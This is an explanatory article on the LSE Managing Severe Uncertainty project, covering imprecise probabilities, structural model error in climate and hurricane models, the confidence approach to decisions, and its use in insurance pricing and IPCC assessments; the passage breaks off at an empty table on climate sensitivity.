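# The LSE Managing Severe Uncertainty Project and Decisions Without Reliable Probabilities

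## The project and why scientific models may not give usable probabilities

Managing Severe Uncertainty is a philosophy research project at the London School of Economics (LSE), based in its Centre for Philosophy of Natural and Social Science (CPNSS). It studies how people should decide when their evidence does not support a single set of probabilities. A government planning flood defences for the 2080s faces this problem, as does an insurer selling cover against a hurricane stronger than any on record. Richard Bradley, a decision theorist, and Roman Frigg, a philosopher of science who studies models, lead the project. According to its official page, *Managing Severe Uncertainty*, severe uncertainty covers missing information about the probabilities of future states, the actions that will be available and their consequences, and how desirable those consequences would be. Policy analysts usually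 call it deep uncertainty.

Britain's Arts and Humanities Research Council gave the project £725,000. Bradley was principal investigator, with Frigg, Katie Steele, Alex Voorhoeve and Charlotte Werndl as co-investigators. The grant ran from March 2013 to early 2016. LSE's *Managing severe uncertainty*, a case study for the UK's 2021 assessment of research, gives the end date as February, while the project page gives March. Casey Helgeson worked on the climate side and wrote papers with both leaders. In February 2015 he and Bradley gave a talk on climate assessments, listed in the calendar of LSE's *Managing Severe Uncertainty* (2015). Joe Roussos was Bradley and Frigg's doctoral student and later their co-author. The project also had a French counterpart at the business school HEC Paris. Bradley and Brian Hill organised a joint workshop for the two projects in connection with the 2015 Paris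 conference Our Common Future Under Climate Change.

LSE now lists the project as archived, but the research has continued. CPNSS funded some of it after the grant ended. The insurer AXA's research fund later gave £30,000 for a study of North Atlantic hurricanes (2019 to 2021), and the Lighthill Risk Network, an insurance-industry body, gave a grant in 2022 for work on catastrophe models. Bradley still describes decision making under severe uncertainty as one of his big projects, and he published a paper on catastrophe insurance in 2025.

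### Two coins

Suppose someone has tossed a coin 1,000 times and counted 500 heads. A second coin is in a stranger's pocket. Nobody has tossed it or looked at it, and it may be bent. For either coin you can buy a ticket that costs £4 and pays £10 if the next toss lands heads.

The textbook method is to maximise expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's worth multiplied by its probability. For sums this small, pounds can stand in for worth. With a probability of one half for heads, the ticket on the first coin is worth 0.5 × £10 − £4 = £1, so buying it maximises expected utility. For the second coin, you have no reason to favour heads over tails, so you might use one half again, which also makes that ticket worth £1. The method then ranks the two tickets equally, although you have a thousand tosses as evidence for the first probability and no evidence for the second.

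Economists call the second coin a case of ambiguity, where it is uncertain which probabilities are right, as opposed to risk, where they are known. One way to represent the difference is to replace a single probability with a set of probabilities, called an imprecise probability. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the first coin's probability of heads has a range of roughly 0.47 to 0.53. For the second coin, 0.3 to 0.7 might seem reasonable, or 0.2 to 0.8, or everything from 0 to 1.

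A set of probabilities gives a set of expected utilities, and a further rule has to turn that set into a choice. The best known is maxmin expected utility, which values an action f by the worst result in the set:

V(f) = min over p in C of EU_p(f)

Here C is the set of probabilities in use, and EU_p(f) is the expected utility of f if p is the right probability. The rule picks the action with the highest V. For the first coin, the ticket's minimum expected gain is £0.70, at a probability of 0.47, so you buy it. For the second coin, with C running from 0.3 to 0.7, the minimum is £3 − £4 = −£1, so you don't. You would also refuse a ticket on tails at the same price. No single probability could justify both refusals, because the probability of heads would have to be below 0.4 to justify refusing the heads ticket and above 0.6 to justify refusing the tails ticket. Yet under the rule you would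 buy the two tickets together, since the pair costs £8 and pays £10 whichever way the coin lands.

The result depends on how wide C is. If the second coin's range were 0.45–0.55, the same rule would favour buying. If it were 0–1, only the worst possible outcome would count, which would rule out nearly every option in most real decisions. If it were a single point, the rule would reduce to expected utility. LSE describes choosing the width as the main challenge for theories of this kind, and Bradley's answer, in brief, is to let it depend on the strength of the evidence and on what is at stake.

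### A fish pond and a casino

Probabilities for hurricanes or the climate usually come from computer models. If a good model produced trustworthy probabilities, C could be very small and the problem would mostly disappear. Frigg's half of the project gives reasons to doubt that good models produce them.

The central paper is *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (2014), by Frigg, Seamus Bradley (not the Bradley who leads the project) and colleagues. It starts from a demon imagined by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace in 1814, who knows the true equations of the world and its exact present state, and can calculate without limit. Frigg and colleagues give him two apprentices with the same powers of calculation. The Senior Apprentice has the true equations but only imprecise measurements of the present. The Freshman also has imprecise measurements, and an equation that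 is slightly wrong.

Their task is to forecast the fish in a pond. Let r be the density of fish as a fraction of the most that the pond can hold, so that r lies between 0 and 1, and let each step take a week. The Freshman uses the logistic map, a standard textbook equation for populations:

r(t+1) = 4 r(t) [1 − r(t)]

The true law has a small extra ingredient:

r(t+1) = (1 − ε) 4 r(t) [1 − r(t)] + ε (16/5) r(t) [1 − 2r(t)² + r(t)³]

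with ε set at 0.1. Plotted together, the two curves are hard to tell apart. The largest error that the Freshman can make in one step is 0.005: from a density of 0.85344 his equation gives 0.50031 for the following week, where the truth is 0.49531.

This is structural model error, which means the equation has the wrong form. Better measurements of the fish would not remove it, and neither would tuning the number 4, because no value of that parameter turns the first equation into the second. The Freshman is unworried because he assumes that a model close to the truth will give forecasts close to the truth. Frigg and colleagues call this assumption the closeness-to-goodness link.

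To test it, they took 1,024 starting points, all consistent with one measurement of the pond, and ran each forward under both equations. They divided the range from 0 to 1 into 32 bins and counted the points in each, which gave a probability forecast for each equation. The two forecasts overlapped well after two weeks and after four, but had almost nothing in common after eight. By then the Freshman gave high probability to densities that would not occur and very low probability to the one that did.

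That could have been an unlucky start, so they repeated the exercise from 2,048 random starts. They measured the gap with relative entropy, the sum over bins of p_F ln(p_F / p_T), where p_F is the Freshman's probability for a bin and p_T is the true one. It is zero when the forecasts agree, and the highest value this experiment could register was about 10.4. The first example had scored 8.23. At eight weeks, the Freshman's forecast was in line with the true one in only about a quarter of the cases, and almost half scored 7 or more. Real forecasters don't have the true probabilities for comparison, so they can't identify the good forecasts this way.

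The Freshman loses money when he uses his probabilities to set betting odds, even at four weeks ahead, where his forecasts look fine. He opens a casino where customers bet on which bin the fish density will fall in four weeks later, and he pays the odds that his probabilities imply. A bin with probability one in a hundred returns £100 on a £1 stake, so if its true chance is one in ten, that £1 bet is worth £10 on average. Nine customers start with £1,000 each and know nothing that he does not. Every round, each stakes a tenth of their wealth on events whose probabilities, according to the Freshman, fall within one band. After 2,500 rounds, seven have multiplied their money at least tenfold and two are broke. Across 2,048 random starts, most casinos with a capital of £1 million fail within a few rounds, and the last one closes after 40.

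The speed of the Freshman's ruin should not be applied to real firms, because he never revises his odds after a loss, whereas any insurer would. However, an insurer of hundred-year storms has few losses to learn from.

Ordinary chaos, the "butterfly effect", is a different problem. In a chaotic system, two nearly identical starting states soon diverge, so a small measurement error makes any forecast of a single value unreliable. The Senior Apprentice faces this problem and copes by forecasting a spread of values. Her spread widens over the weeks and becomes less informative, but it still accurately reflects what she can know. The Freshman's spread puts high probability on the wrong values. Even if he had the exact starting state, his equation would give the wrong path from it. Erica Thompson, who studies climate models, named this sensitivity to a model's form the hawkmoth effect. Frigg and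 colleagues consider it worse than the butterfly effect because it has no remedy comparable to the Senior Apprentice's.

Frigg and colleagues object to assigning probabilities to the models as well, which would mean listing the possible equations, weighting each by how likely it is to be true, and averaging the forecasts. They argue that nobody can list "all possible models" of a pond, let alone of the atmosphere, that there is no natural way to weight such a list, and that the available models may not include a correct one.

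Frigg and colleagues offer a more modest proposal, which they call tentative. The Freshman can shorten his odds by refusing to treat any event as less likely than some threshold. With a threshold of 0.05 only two customers still beat the house, with 0.1 one does, and with 0.2 none. His betting numbers are then no longer probabilities, because they can add up to more than one. With a threshold of 0.2, if the model gives an event a probability of 0.95, he bets as though the event had 0.95 and its opposite had 0.2. Such a pair can be read as a range, with the event's probability somewhere between 0.8 and 0.95, which connects the pond example to the sets of probabilities that Richard Bradley works with. The threshold corresponds to the width of C, and Frigg and colleagues suggest treating it as a measure of how inadequate the model is. But they found that 0.2 was enough by running the casino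 against the true equation, which no insurer has.

### The UK's climate projections

The researchers' real target was UKCP09, the climate projections that the British government published in 2009 for planners and businesses. It gave probabilities for local conditions up to the 2090s, including the temperature of the hottest day in central London in 2080. A companion tool generated daily weather series for future thirty-year periods on a 5-kilometre grid, under three emissions scenarios.

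Frigg, David Stainforth and Leonard Smith examined the foundations of the UKCP09 projections in a 2015 paper, *An Assessment of the Foundational Assumptions in High-Resolution Climate Projections*. The UKCP09 team knew that their main model had structural errors, so they added a statistical term to represent the gap between the model and the world. Since nobody can measure that gap for a future climate, they estimated it from the gap between their model and a group of other climate models. Frigg, Stainforth and Smith rejected the assumption that differences among models are a fair proxy for the difference between a model and the real climate. Current models share some errors, which comparing them with one another cannot expose. They also saw little reason to expect that a later statistical correction could repair a model in a climate unlike any on record. According to LSE, Frigg's general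 conclusion is that, on local scales, neither refining one model nor adding statistical error terms makes the projections more informative.

This criticism applies to precise forecasts, which place a quantity within a small range at a particular time. Frigg and colleagues say explicitly that it casts no doubt on human-caused climate change, which both basic physics and observation support. Some forecasts about the pond are also safe, such as that the density will stay between 0 and 1.

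The Met Office, the UK's national weather service, replaced UKCP09 with a new set of climate projections, UKCP18, in November 2018. UKCP18 also includes probabilistic projections, alongside runs of individual global, regional and local models, so the question UKCP09 prompted about how far to trust such probabilities remains.

### Does the climate behave like the pond?

The fish equation proves only that a small structural error can ruin a forecast, so Frigg and colleagues turned to the mathematics of structural stability. Roughly, a system is structurally stable if a small change to its equations leaves the overall pattern of its behaviour intact. In two dimensions, any system has stable ones arbitrarily close to it, but Stephen Smale showed in 1966 that some systems in higher dimensions have no stable neighbours. Climate models have an enormous number of dimensions. Frigg and colleagues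 concluded that the burden of proof should shift to anyone who forecasts with a nonlinear model, who should have to argue that the model is stable. They acknowledged that they had no rigorous proof that instability makes probability forecasts drift apart as they did in the pond, and offered plausibility arguments instead.

Eric Winsberg and his co-authors challenged this step. *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments* (Winsberg and Goodwin 2016) criticises both the general argument and its use against climate science. Winsberg argues in part that most climate science is immune to worries about the butterfly effect, according to a review of his later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Climate projections concern averages and frequencies over decades, which can be predictable even when the weather on a given day is not. The pond example lends this some support,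 because after 16 and 32 weeks the two forecasts grow similar again as both settle towards a long-run pattern. Frigg and colleagues had anticipated this point, writing that similar equations are not guaranteed to have similar long-run patterns and that a climate under changing conditions may not have a fixed long-run pattern to settle into.

Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017) focus on the mathematics in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*. They accept that in some cases a model's structural error destroys the skill of its forecasts faster than ordinary chaos does, and ask how common such cases are. They consider the comparison with chaos overstated. In ordinary chaos, small errors grow exponentially, at a rate that can be used to estimate when a forecast will fail. A lack of structural stability has no such rate, because it is a topological property, which concerns the shape of a system's behaviour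 and not distances. It is therefore not enough by itself to estimate how large a forecast error will be or when it will occur.

The model of a pendulum without friction is structurally unstable, because adding even the slightest friction turns endless swinging into a slow decline to rest. The frictionless model predicts the next ten swings very well, but it is useless for predicting where the pendulum will be tomorrow.

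The pond shows the reverse, because the Freshman's forecasts fail even though the pond's two equations are topologically equivalent. Both equations describe a single hump that climbs from 0 to exactly 1 at the midpoint and falls back to 0, and the equivalence follows from a standard theorem about maps of this kind. So the pond is not an instance of the instability that the general argument relies on, and stability theorems give poor support for extending the result from the fish to the climate. Smale's theorem and the failure of the Freshman's forecasts are therefore two separate pieces of evidence.

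Another question is which changes to the equations should count. Smale's result covers every smooth system, including many that no physicist would accept as a description of an atmosphere. Lam (2021), in *Climate modelling and structural stability*, an outside assessment of the dispute, points out that the theorem allows whole classes of climate models to be stable. The theorem also doesn't show that "most" systems are unstable in the everyday sense of "most", because it is about which systems lie close to which, not how many are unstable.

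In *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, Frigg and Smith (2022) reply to Winsberg, who by their count had dismissed their points in at least four publications, and maintain that his criticisms fail. They defend the claim that if a model's dynamics are structurally unstable, structural error limits in principle what probability forecasts it can give to decision-makers. A critic can accept this and still ask whether a particular climate model is structurally unstable, and over what period that would matter.

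Lam sides with neither camp entirely. He observes that both agree structural error can be a real worry in certain cases, but differ over how widely it applies. Against Winsberg's side, he argues that a difference in the shape of behaviour can matter even without a measure of distance, for instance if the real climate can settle into a state that the model does not have. But he does not want modellers to have to prove stability before anyone may use their work, since that requirement might disqualify most climate models. He asks instead for a check that each projection, for its particular purpose, does not depend on a small change in the model's structure.

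The pond example in the 2014 argument shows that a nearly perfect model can give ruinous probabilities, and no one in the dispute denies this. The critics are right that the theorems do not show that climate models generally behave this way. But the objections to UKCP09 hardly depend on the theorems. They rest on the errors that climate models share and on the difference between recorded climates and those of the 2080s. A planner who wants a number for London in 2080 therefore has models that disagree, each known to be wrong in some respect, and must still decide how wide a range of probabilities to take from them.

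## How the confidence approach turns conflicting models into a decision

Brian Hill, a decision theorist at HEC Paris, proposed that the width of the range should depend on how much the decision matters. His maxim in *Confidence and decision* (2013) is that the larger the stakes, the more confidence a probability judgement needs before it may play a role in the decision. Bradley developed the idea in his book *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017), where the weight of scientific evidence determines the confidence. Roussos, Bradley and Frigg then adapted it in *Making confident decisions with model ensembles* (2021) to model ensembles, collections of different, often conflicting, models of the same system. LSE's account of the research attributes the method to Bradley and Frigg, but their paper with Roussos credits the underlying decision theory to Hill.

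### From nested sets to a choice

The untested coin in the stranger's pocket illustrates the steps. You begin with a series of claims about its probability of heads, each less precise than the one before: exactly 0.5, between 0.45 and 0.55, between 0.3 and 0.7, between 0 and 1. These sets are nested, meaning each lies inside the next. You then rank the claims by confidence, which reflects the amount and quality of the evidence for each. A wider range never has less confidence than a narrower one inside it, because the wider claim is true whenever the narrower one is.

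There could be any number of sets, so Roussos, Bradley and Frigg sort them into a few levels of confidence, such as low, medium and high, and treat all the sets in a level as equally well supported. The labels have to follow a standard that the decision-maker also uses for other decisions. Otherwise someone with poor evidence for everything could call the least bad set "high".

Next you assess the stakes on a scale from 0 to 1, for instance by looking at the worst possible outcome. Your cautiousness function, D, says how much confidence you require at those stakes. You take the narrowest set at the required level, because a wider one at the same level would cost precision and add no confidence. Finally you apply a decision rule to that set. With maxmin expected utility, which judges an option by its lowest expected utility, the value of an option f is

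V(f) = min over p in D(f) of EU_p(f)

where D(f) is the set that your cautiousness assigns to f. It replaces the fixed set C.

Suppose a £4 ticket pays £10 if a coin lands heads, and you are confident enough for a bet of this size that the probability of heads is between 0.45 and 0.55. The lowest expected gain is £0.50, so you buy. If the ticket costs £4 million and pays £10 million, you may want more confidence and use the wider range of 0.3 to 0.7. The lowest expected gain is then −£1 million, so you refuse.

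The confidence approach also works with other decision rules. In *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, Hill (2016) develops a version in which a preference between two options stays indeterminate when your confidence in the relevant beliefs is too low for the stakes.

This is more complicated than plain maxmin, and Hill (2018), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, defends it mainly because it separates beliefs from values. If Ann applies plain maxmin to the range 0–1 and Bob applies it to 0.25–0.75, nobody can tell whether Bob knows more than Ann or just minds uncertainty less. In Hill's model, they can share one ranking of the sets and differ only in cautiousness. For a public decision, experts can therefore supply the ranking and policymakers the cautiousness. In a plain-language chapter, *Environmental Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, Roussos, Bradley and Frigg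 divide the work inside an insurance company in a similar way. The science department provides the sets, senior managers decide how to measure stakes, and the shareholders' appetite for uncertainty ultimately determines the cautiousness.

### Pricing a hurricane contract

The worked example in the 2021 paper is simplified and uses made-up figures. An insurer wants to sell a single contract, which pays $100,000 if a hurricane strikes Fort Lauderdale, Florida, in 2021 and nothing otherwise. Ten models each give a probability of a strike. Each model's weight is its score on past hurricanes, calculated with a scoring rule.

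| Model | Probability of a strike | Weight (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0070 | 23.7 |
| 2 | 0.0071 | 20.7 |
| 3 | 0.0068 | 15.8 |
| 4 | 0.0074 | 11.6 |
| 5 | 0.0076 | 11.5 |
| 6 | 0.0061 | 7.3 |
| 7 | 0.0083 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 0.0086 | 3.0 |
| 9 | 0.0091 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 0.0092 | 1.6 |

The minimum price has to cover the expected payout and the cost of the capital that the insurer holds in reserve. Here the insurer holds the full $100,000 and capital costs 5% a year, so

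minimum price = 0.05 × $100,000 + p × $100,000 = $5,000 + p × $100,000

where p is the probability of a strike. The usual practice is to take the weighted average of the models, 0.0072, which gives $5,000 + $720 = $5,720. Underwriters who distrust the average sometimes inflate it. If they double it to 0.0144, the price becomes $5,000 + $1,440 = $6,440.

To use the confidence approach, the insurer starts from the best-scoring model, at 0.0070, and adds the others in order of score. Two models give the range 0.0070–0.0071, three give 0.0068–0.0071, five give 0.0068–0.0076, and all ten give 0.0061–0.0092. At first the insurer assigns low confidence to the ranges from up to four models, medium to those from five to seven, and high to those from eight to ten. But the modellers doubt model 8, which they built for a different region, and its output would be the upper end of the eight-model range,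 the narrowest with high confidence. The insurer therefore moves that range down to medium.

The contract is the insurer's entire business, so a claim could ruin it, but no lives depend on the decision. The insurer puts the stakes at 0.75. Its cautiousness function requires low confidence for stakes below 0.6, medium from 0.6 to 0.9, and high above that. The insurer therefore needs medium confidence, and the narrowest range at that level is [0.0068, 0.0076]. A higher probability is worse for the insurer, so maxmin uses 0.0076, and the price is $5,000 + $760 = $5,760.

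Roussos, Bradley and Frigg also price the contract for an insurer that sells twenty of them and spreads the same $100,000 of capital across all twenty, which lowers the capital cost to $250 per contract. They calculate only the medium-confidence price, but the same formula gives the prices for the other two levels.

| Method | Probability used | Price, one contract | Price each, twenty contracts |
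|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 0.0070 | $5,700 | $950 |
| Weighted average | 0.0072 | $5,720 | $970 |
| Medium confidence | 0.0076 | $5,760 | $1,010 |
| High confidence | 0.0091 | $5,910 | $1,160 |
| Doubled average | 0.0144 | $6,440 | $1,690 |

With twenty contracts, the medium-confidence price is 4.1% above the average price and 40% below the doubled price. Roussos, Bradley and Frigg regard the 40% gap as money lost to unjustified caution. But the gap depends heavily on the doubling, which Roussos acknowledges is a simplification in his doctoral thesis, *Policymaking under scientific uncertainty* (2020). Insurers had told the researchers only that underwriters adjust prices by judgement. Some of the caution may also be justified. If all ten models share an error, as Frigg argued that climate models do, no range built from their outputs will reveal it. The twenty-contract example also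 assumes unrealistically little capital, because one storm over Fort Lauderdale could bring $2 million in claims against the $100,000 held.

People who heard Roussos present the example objected that the price comes from model 5, which the insurer ranks below model 1. He replies that maxmin is used to select an action, here a price, and not to identify the best model. The insurer would use model 1 alone at low stakes, but at 0.75 it isn't confident enough in model 1 to do so.

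The insurer's dislike of uncertainty affects the decision in two ways, through the cautiousness function and through the choice of a pessimistic rule such as maxmin. Roussos concedes that, even if someone had measured that dislike, he does not know which cautiousness function should be paired with maxmin to match it.

### Why not take the average?

The firm Risk Management Solutions (RMS) sells insurers a hurricane forecast that averages 13 models. Some of these models rest on two incompatible explanations for the quiet hurricane seasons of the 1970s and 1980s, and averaging them produces a forecast that matches neither. One explanation is a natural cycle in the Atlantic, which may turn cool again. The other is particles in the atmosphere, mainly from volcanoes, and the models based on it predict more landfalls.

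Averaging also hides how far apart the models are. Ten models that all give 0.0072 and ten whose estimates are scattered widely around it can have the same average, and an insurer who maximises expected utility would charge the same price in both cases. Roussos, Bradley and Frigg think that an insurer with a lot to lose has good reason to treat the two cases differently.

The weights are another weak point, because they come from testing the models on past storms, of which there are few. The standard database lists about 300 hurricanes that have hit the US Atlantic coast, only a third of them major, and it has far fewer for any one region. British regulators require an insurer to hold enough capital to fail at most once in 200 years, but usable records cover at most 120 years.

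Experts also disagree about how to score a forecast. Australia's Bureau of Meteorology lists more than 50 methods for checking probability forecasts. A well-known one, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. If a hurricane struck Fort Lauderdale, model 6 would score 0.988 and model 10 would score 0.982, although model 10's probability was 50% higher. The choice of method depends partly on what one values in a forecast, and an insurer who bought the average to stay out of scientific disputes is poorly placed to make that choice.

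Roussos, Bradley and Frigg accept averaging where the uncertainty is small, the data are plentiful and different scoring rules give similar results. If an average has predicted better than any single model, they are willing to put it at the centre of the nested sets and widen the range around it as the stakes rise. Their own example also uses the scores, but only to order the models, so it does not need exact weights.

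### When nobody can rank the models

They consider how to build the sets the main research question still facing the approach, and they offer a decision tree for it. The first step is to check whether any model can serve as the centre, either because it scores best or because experts favour it for other reasons. If different models score best under different scoring rules, the range across those models can be the centre.

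Once there is a centre, if the other models can be reliably ranked, the sets grow by adding them in that order, as in the toy case. Otherwise, the sets grow by adding whichever output is numerically closest. Real hurricane models probably require this second method, because there is little data for scoring them. Closeness is a poor substitute for a ranking, because a model's output can be close to the best model's for reasons unrelated to the model's quality.

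Without a central model, the modeller may be able to use statistics to build the nested sets. One method from climate science weights every model equally, takes the mean of their results, fits a bell curve to the spread and uses the curve's central 50%, 80% and so on as the sets. This assumes that the models are equally good, and it counts near-duplicates separately.

The last case in the tree is ensembles for which none of this is defensible. David Stainforth and colleagues argued in 2007 that global climate models were in this position. In their view, the full range of outputs shows only what nobody can rule out, and further research would probably widen it. Roussos, Bradley and Frigg call this view extreme but accept that, if it is right, even the widest range from the models warrants only low confidence. A decision-maker who faces high stakes and requires high confidence must then use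 a range wider than any the models support, and in the extreme case [0, 1].

On that range, the maxmin price of the Fort Lauderdale contract is $5,000 + $100,000 = $105,000, which is more than the contract could pay out, so the insurer would in effect refuse to sell. An insurer can do that, but a government cannot avoid deciding on a flood barrier, and using maxmin on [0, 1] it would only compare worst cases.

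### From one contract to a whole company

Bradley (2024), in *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain*, which came out in print in 2025, extends the method from a single contract to everything an insurer has sold, known as its book. Normally, the insurer picks an acceptable probability of ruin, κ, and holds just enough capital to keep the chance of larger losses below κ. Bradley adds a second setting, γ, for the confidence that the insurer requires in that calculation. The capital for a book b becomes

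Z = the smallest x such that P_b(losses > x) ≤ κ for every P in the set with confidence γ

The insurer calculates the capital under each probability function in the set and holds the largest amount. It prices a new contract the same way. Under a standard industry formula, the price is the expected loss plus a charge proportional to the standard deviation of the losses, and the insurer uses the highest price that any function in the set produces.

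Competition usually fixes the market price, so in practice an insurer decides how much to sell in each market. Suppose hurricane cover in Florida and earthquake cover in Pakistan have the same best estimate of losses, but the evidence for Florida is much stronger. At any given level of confidence, the range for Pakistan is wider, so its minimum price is higher. If the market price is the same in both, the insurer should choose Florida. An insurer that already has many contracts in Florida has to weigh this against the benefit of spreading its risks. Research can lower the minimum price even when it leaves the best estimate unchanged, because it narrows the range needed for a given level of confidence.

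Bradley also uses the method to explain part of the trade in reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. In his example, a cautious insurer considers three models of its losses and needs about $7 million of extra capital to cut its risk of ruin from 5% to 0.2%. A reinsurer that is indifferent to ambiguity uses one of the models and needs only $5 million. A deal could therefore save the cost of holding the other $2 million. But this saving exists only because the reinsurer disregards two of the models, and if one of those is right, the reinsurer holds too little capital.

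The evidence that companies use this work comes mainly from LSE's case study for the 2021 research assessment, in which universities present the effects of their own research. LSE says the science unit of the insurer AXA XL contacted Bradley and Frigg after reading their papers, gave them access to details of the RMS models under non-disclosure agreements, and received their recommendations in 2017. According to LSE, the work has since informed decisions at the company, most notably on natural catastrophes in the North Atlantic.

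In a more cautious statement from November 2018, the company's science managers called Bradley and Frigg influential and wrote that "we are currently assessing methods to implement some of their recommendations". They did not go as far as saying that AXA XL sets prices this way. LSE gives no prices or results, citing commercial sensitivity.

The case study also describes effects on two start-ups. Tom Philp, who had worked with the researchers at AXA XL, founded the climate-risk firm Maximum Information and credits their work with shaping it. Bradley and Frigg advise the firm. The head of Syntherion, a Swiss company that makes risk software for banks, regularly visits CPNSS and says the researchers' work influenced the company's concepts. LSE also reports that the approach informed confidential advice that Andrew Wong gave to the Bank of England. Wong said the approach had deepened his appreciation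 of problems with models and uncertainty.

### Broome's advice

The philosopher John Broome thinks that a lack of firm probabilities is no reason to look for a new decision rule. "Stick with expected value theory, since it is very well founded," he wrote in a 2012 book on climate ethics, and do your best with the probabilities and values. He is more guarded in his later paper *A Small Chance of Disaster*, where he says that the only sound justification he knows is to defend the theory's axioms one by one. He accepts that there are genuine reasons to doubt the theory, but considers it "nearer to the truth than the alternatives". An insurer who followed his advice would settle on one probability, perhaps 0.0072.

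Bradley and Steele (2015), in *Making Climate Decisions*, quote the 2012 passage and ask how someone with a divided mind can reach a precise probability without being arbitrary. Further discussion among experts may not produce agreement, and averaging their views requires choosing weights. Bradley and Steele treat rules such as Hill's as candidates for rational choice but decline to say what rationality ultimately requires.

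Hill's case against Broome's position starts with a doctor whose two patients each have a two-thirds probability of having a disease that calls for invasive treatment. All the tests on one patient support that figure, while the evidence on the other is contradictory. Expected utility theory requires the same recommendation for both, but Hill doubts that it would be unreasonable to be more careful with the second patient.

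Hill also answers a traditional argument for precise probabilities, that a bookmaker can exploit anyone who lacks them by selling a package of bets that loses money whatever happens. He proves that a bookmaker cannot do this to a maxmin bettor who follows the confidence approach. Because the sets of probability functions are nested, at least one function belongs to all of them, and the bettor never pays more for a bet than its expected value under that function. The total price therefore cannot exceed the most that the package could pay.

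Hill leaves more room for dispute over series of decisions, where critics say departing from expected utility causes trouble. He refers to replies published elsewhere and argues that the failure of expected utility under severe uncertainty matters more. Someone who gives more weight to consistency over time could still side with Broome.

### Should the size of the bet matter?

Another worry is that you buy the £4 ticket but refuse the £4 million one, even though the odds and the evidence about the coin are the same for both. If each extra pound is worth the same to you, you would make the same choice for both tickets under either expected utility or plain maxmin.

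Ordinary risk aversion would also make you careful when millions are at stake, but it would make you equally careful about betting on either coin, because both have the same best estimate. Under the confidence approach, you become much more careful about the untested coin than about the one with a thousand recorded tosses, because the untested coin's range widens much faster as you demand more confidence.

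Hill accepts that choices will change with the size of the stakes, and says this is where his approach differs from other theories that use sets of probabilities. He denies that such changes are irrational. If you know only that an urn of 100 balls contains at least 10 black and at least 20 white ones, you might refuse to pay more than $100,000 for a bet that pays $1 million on black, but happily pay more than 10 cents for one that pays $1.

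Hill proposes replacing the requirement that stakes make no difference with a weaker one. If you would buy a bet at certain odds when the stakes are high, you would also buy it at those odds when the stakes are lower. Raising the stakes can therefore make you refuse odds you would have accepted for less money, but not the reverse.

Bradley argues in defence that any choice of range trades specificity against robustness. A precise estimate lets you pick the best action if the estimate is right, whereas a wide range leads to an action that is acceptable under more possibilities. He finds it plausible that people with more to lose will want more robustness, but his framework doesn't require it. A decision-maker can demand the same confidence for every decision, which brings back a fixed set of probabilities. Bradley's insurance formulas do this for simplicity.

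Neither reply settles what counts as one decision. Someone who judges each £4 ticket separately could buy a million of them on the same toss, one at a time, but refuse the same million tickets as a package. Hill's proof rules out a certain loss, but not this behaviour. Insurers face this problem because they sell contracts one by one, and a single hurricane can trigger thousands of them. Bradley's formulas reduce the problem by applying one level of confidence to the insurer's whole book of contracts, so a contract isn't treated as a small decision just because an underwriter looks at it alone.

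## Using confidence judgements in climate assessment and policy

The confidence approach requires experts to give probability ranges and judge how well the evidence supports each one. Climate scientists already publish something close to this in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for its 195 member governments.

### Likelihood and confidence

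IPCC authors describe uncertainty on two scales. The likelihood scale gives fixed names to probability ranges. "Likely" means 66–100%, "very likely" 90–100%, "very unlikely" 0–10% and "extremely unlikely" 0–5%. The confidence scale has five levels, from very low to very high. A team of authors chooses a level by considering the amount, quality and variety of the evidence, and how well the sources agree.

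A finding can have both a confidence label and a likelihood label. The 2013 report states, with medium confidence, that 1983–2012 was likely the warmest thirty-year period in the Northern Hemisphere for 1,400 years. A likelihood label alone implies high or very high confidence.

The two scales were not always separate. Guidance for the 2001 report tied each confidence level to a probability, so that medium confidence meant 33–67%. The 2010 guidance, which the IPCC used for its last two full assessments, removed that link. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (Lempert and colleagues, 2024) explains that if a finding is likely, its opposite must be unlikely, but low confidence in a finding does not imply high confidence in its opposite. Low confidence means that the finding is the best available statement and that new research could easily change it. Janzwood interviewed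 some IPCC authors for *Confident, likely, or both?* (2020) and found persistent confusion about how to apply the system.

### Why a ranking is enough

In *Climate Change Assessments* (2017), Bradley, Helgeson and Hill ask how a policymaker could use findings in this form. Expected utility theory requires a precise probability, which "likely" does not provide, and its formula does not include confidence. Maxmin expected utility can use the probability range, but it treats the range the same way whether it is held with medium or high confidence.

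Economists have proposed rules that do use something like confidence, by attaching a numerical weight to each probability function. The simplest takes a weighted average of the expected utilities:

V(f) = α₁ EU_p₁(f) + α₂ EU_p₂(f) + …

where the weights α add up to 1. This amounts to averaging the probabilities and then maximising expected utility, so it cannot justify preferring a bet on a well-tested coin to a bet on an unknown one. The "smooth ambiguity" model of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji avoids that problem by transforming each expected utility before averaging, in a way that penalises a wide spread. But both rules need exact weights, and the IPCC provides only an order. Its authors can say that they have more confidence in one claim than in another, but not how much more.

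Suppose a flood barrier has an expected gain of 10 under one probability function and an expected loss of 20 under another, and the experts have more confidence in the first function. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give an average of +1, so you build, but weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give −2, so you don't. Both pairs of weights fit the experts' ranking, so the ranking alone doesn't determine whether to build under this method. The nested-sets method needs only the ranking. If the decision requires little confidence, you use the first function alone and build. If it requires more, you use both functions, and under maxmin you don't build.

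### Climate sensitivity

To show how IPCC findings fit into nested sets, Bradley and colleagues use equilibrium climate sensitivity. This is how much the world's average surface temperature would eventually rise if carbon dioxide doubled from its pre-industrial level and the climate had centuries to settle. The 2013 report contained three findings about it:

- likely between 1.5°C and 4.5°C (high confidence)
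- extremely unlikely below 1°C (high confidence)
- very unlikely above 6°C (medium confidence)

The medium-confidence set may contain only probability distributions for climate sensitivity that are consistent with all three findings. Distributions in the high-confidence set have to be consistent with only the two findings that the IPCC made with high confidence, so the set can also include distributions that put more probability above 6°C. It is therefore wider, as the method requires.

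The findings limit these sets but do not fully determine them, so Bradley and colleagues drew illustrative curves, two for the inner set and three more for the outer one, and read the probability ranges from those curves.

| Climate sensitivity | Medium confidence | High confidence |
|---|---|---|
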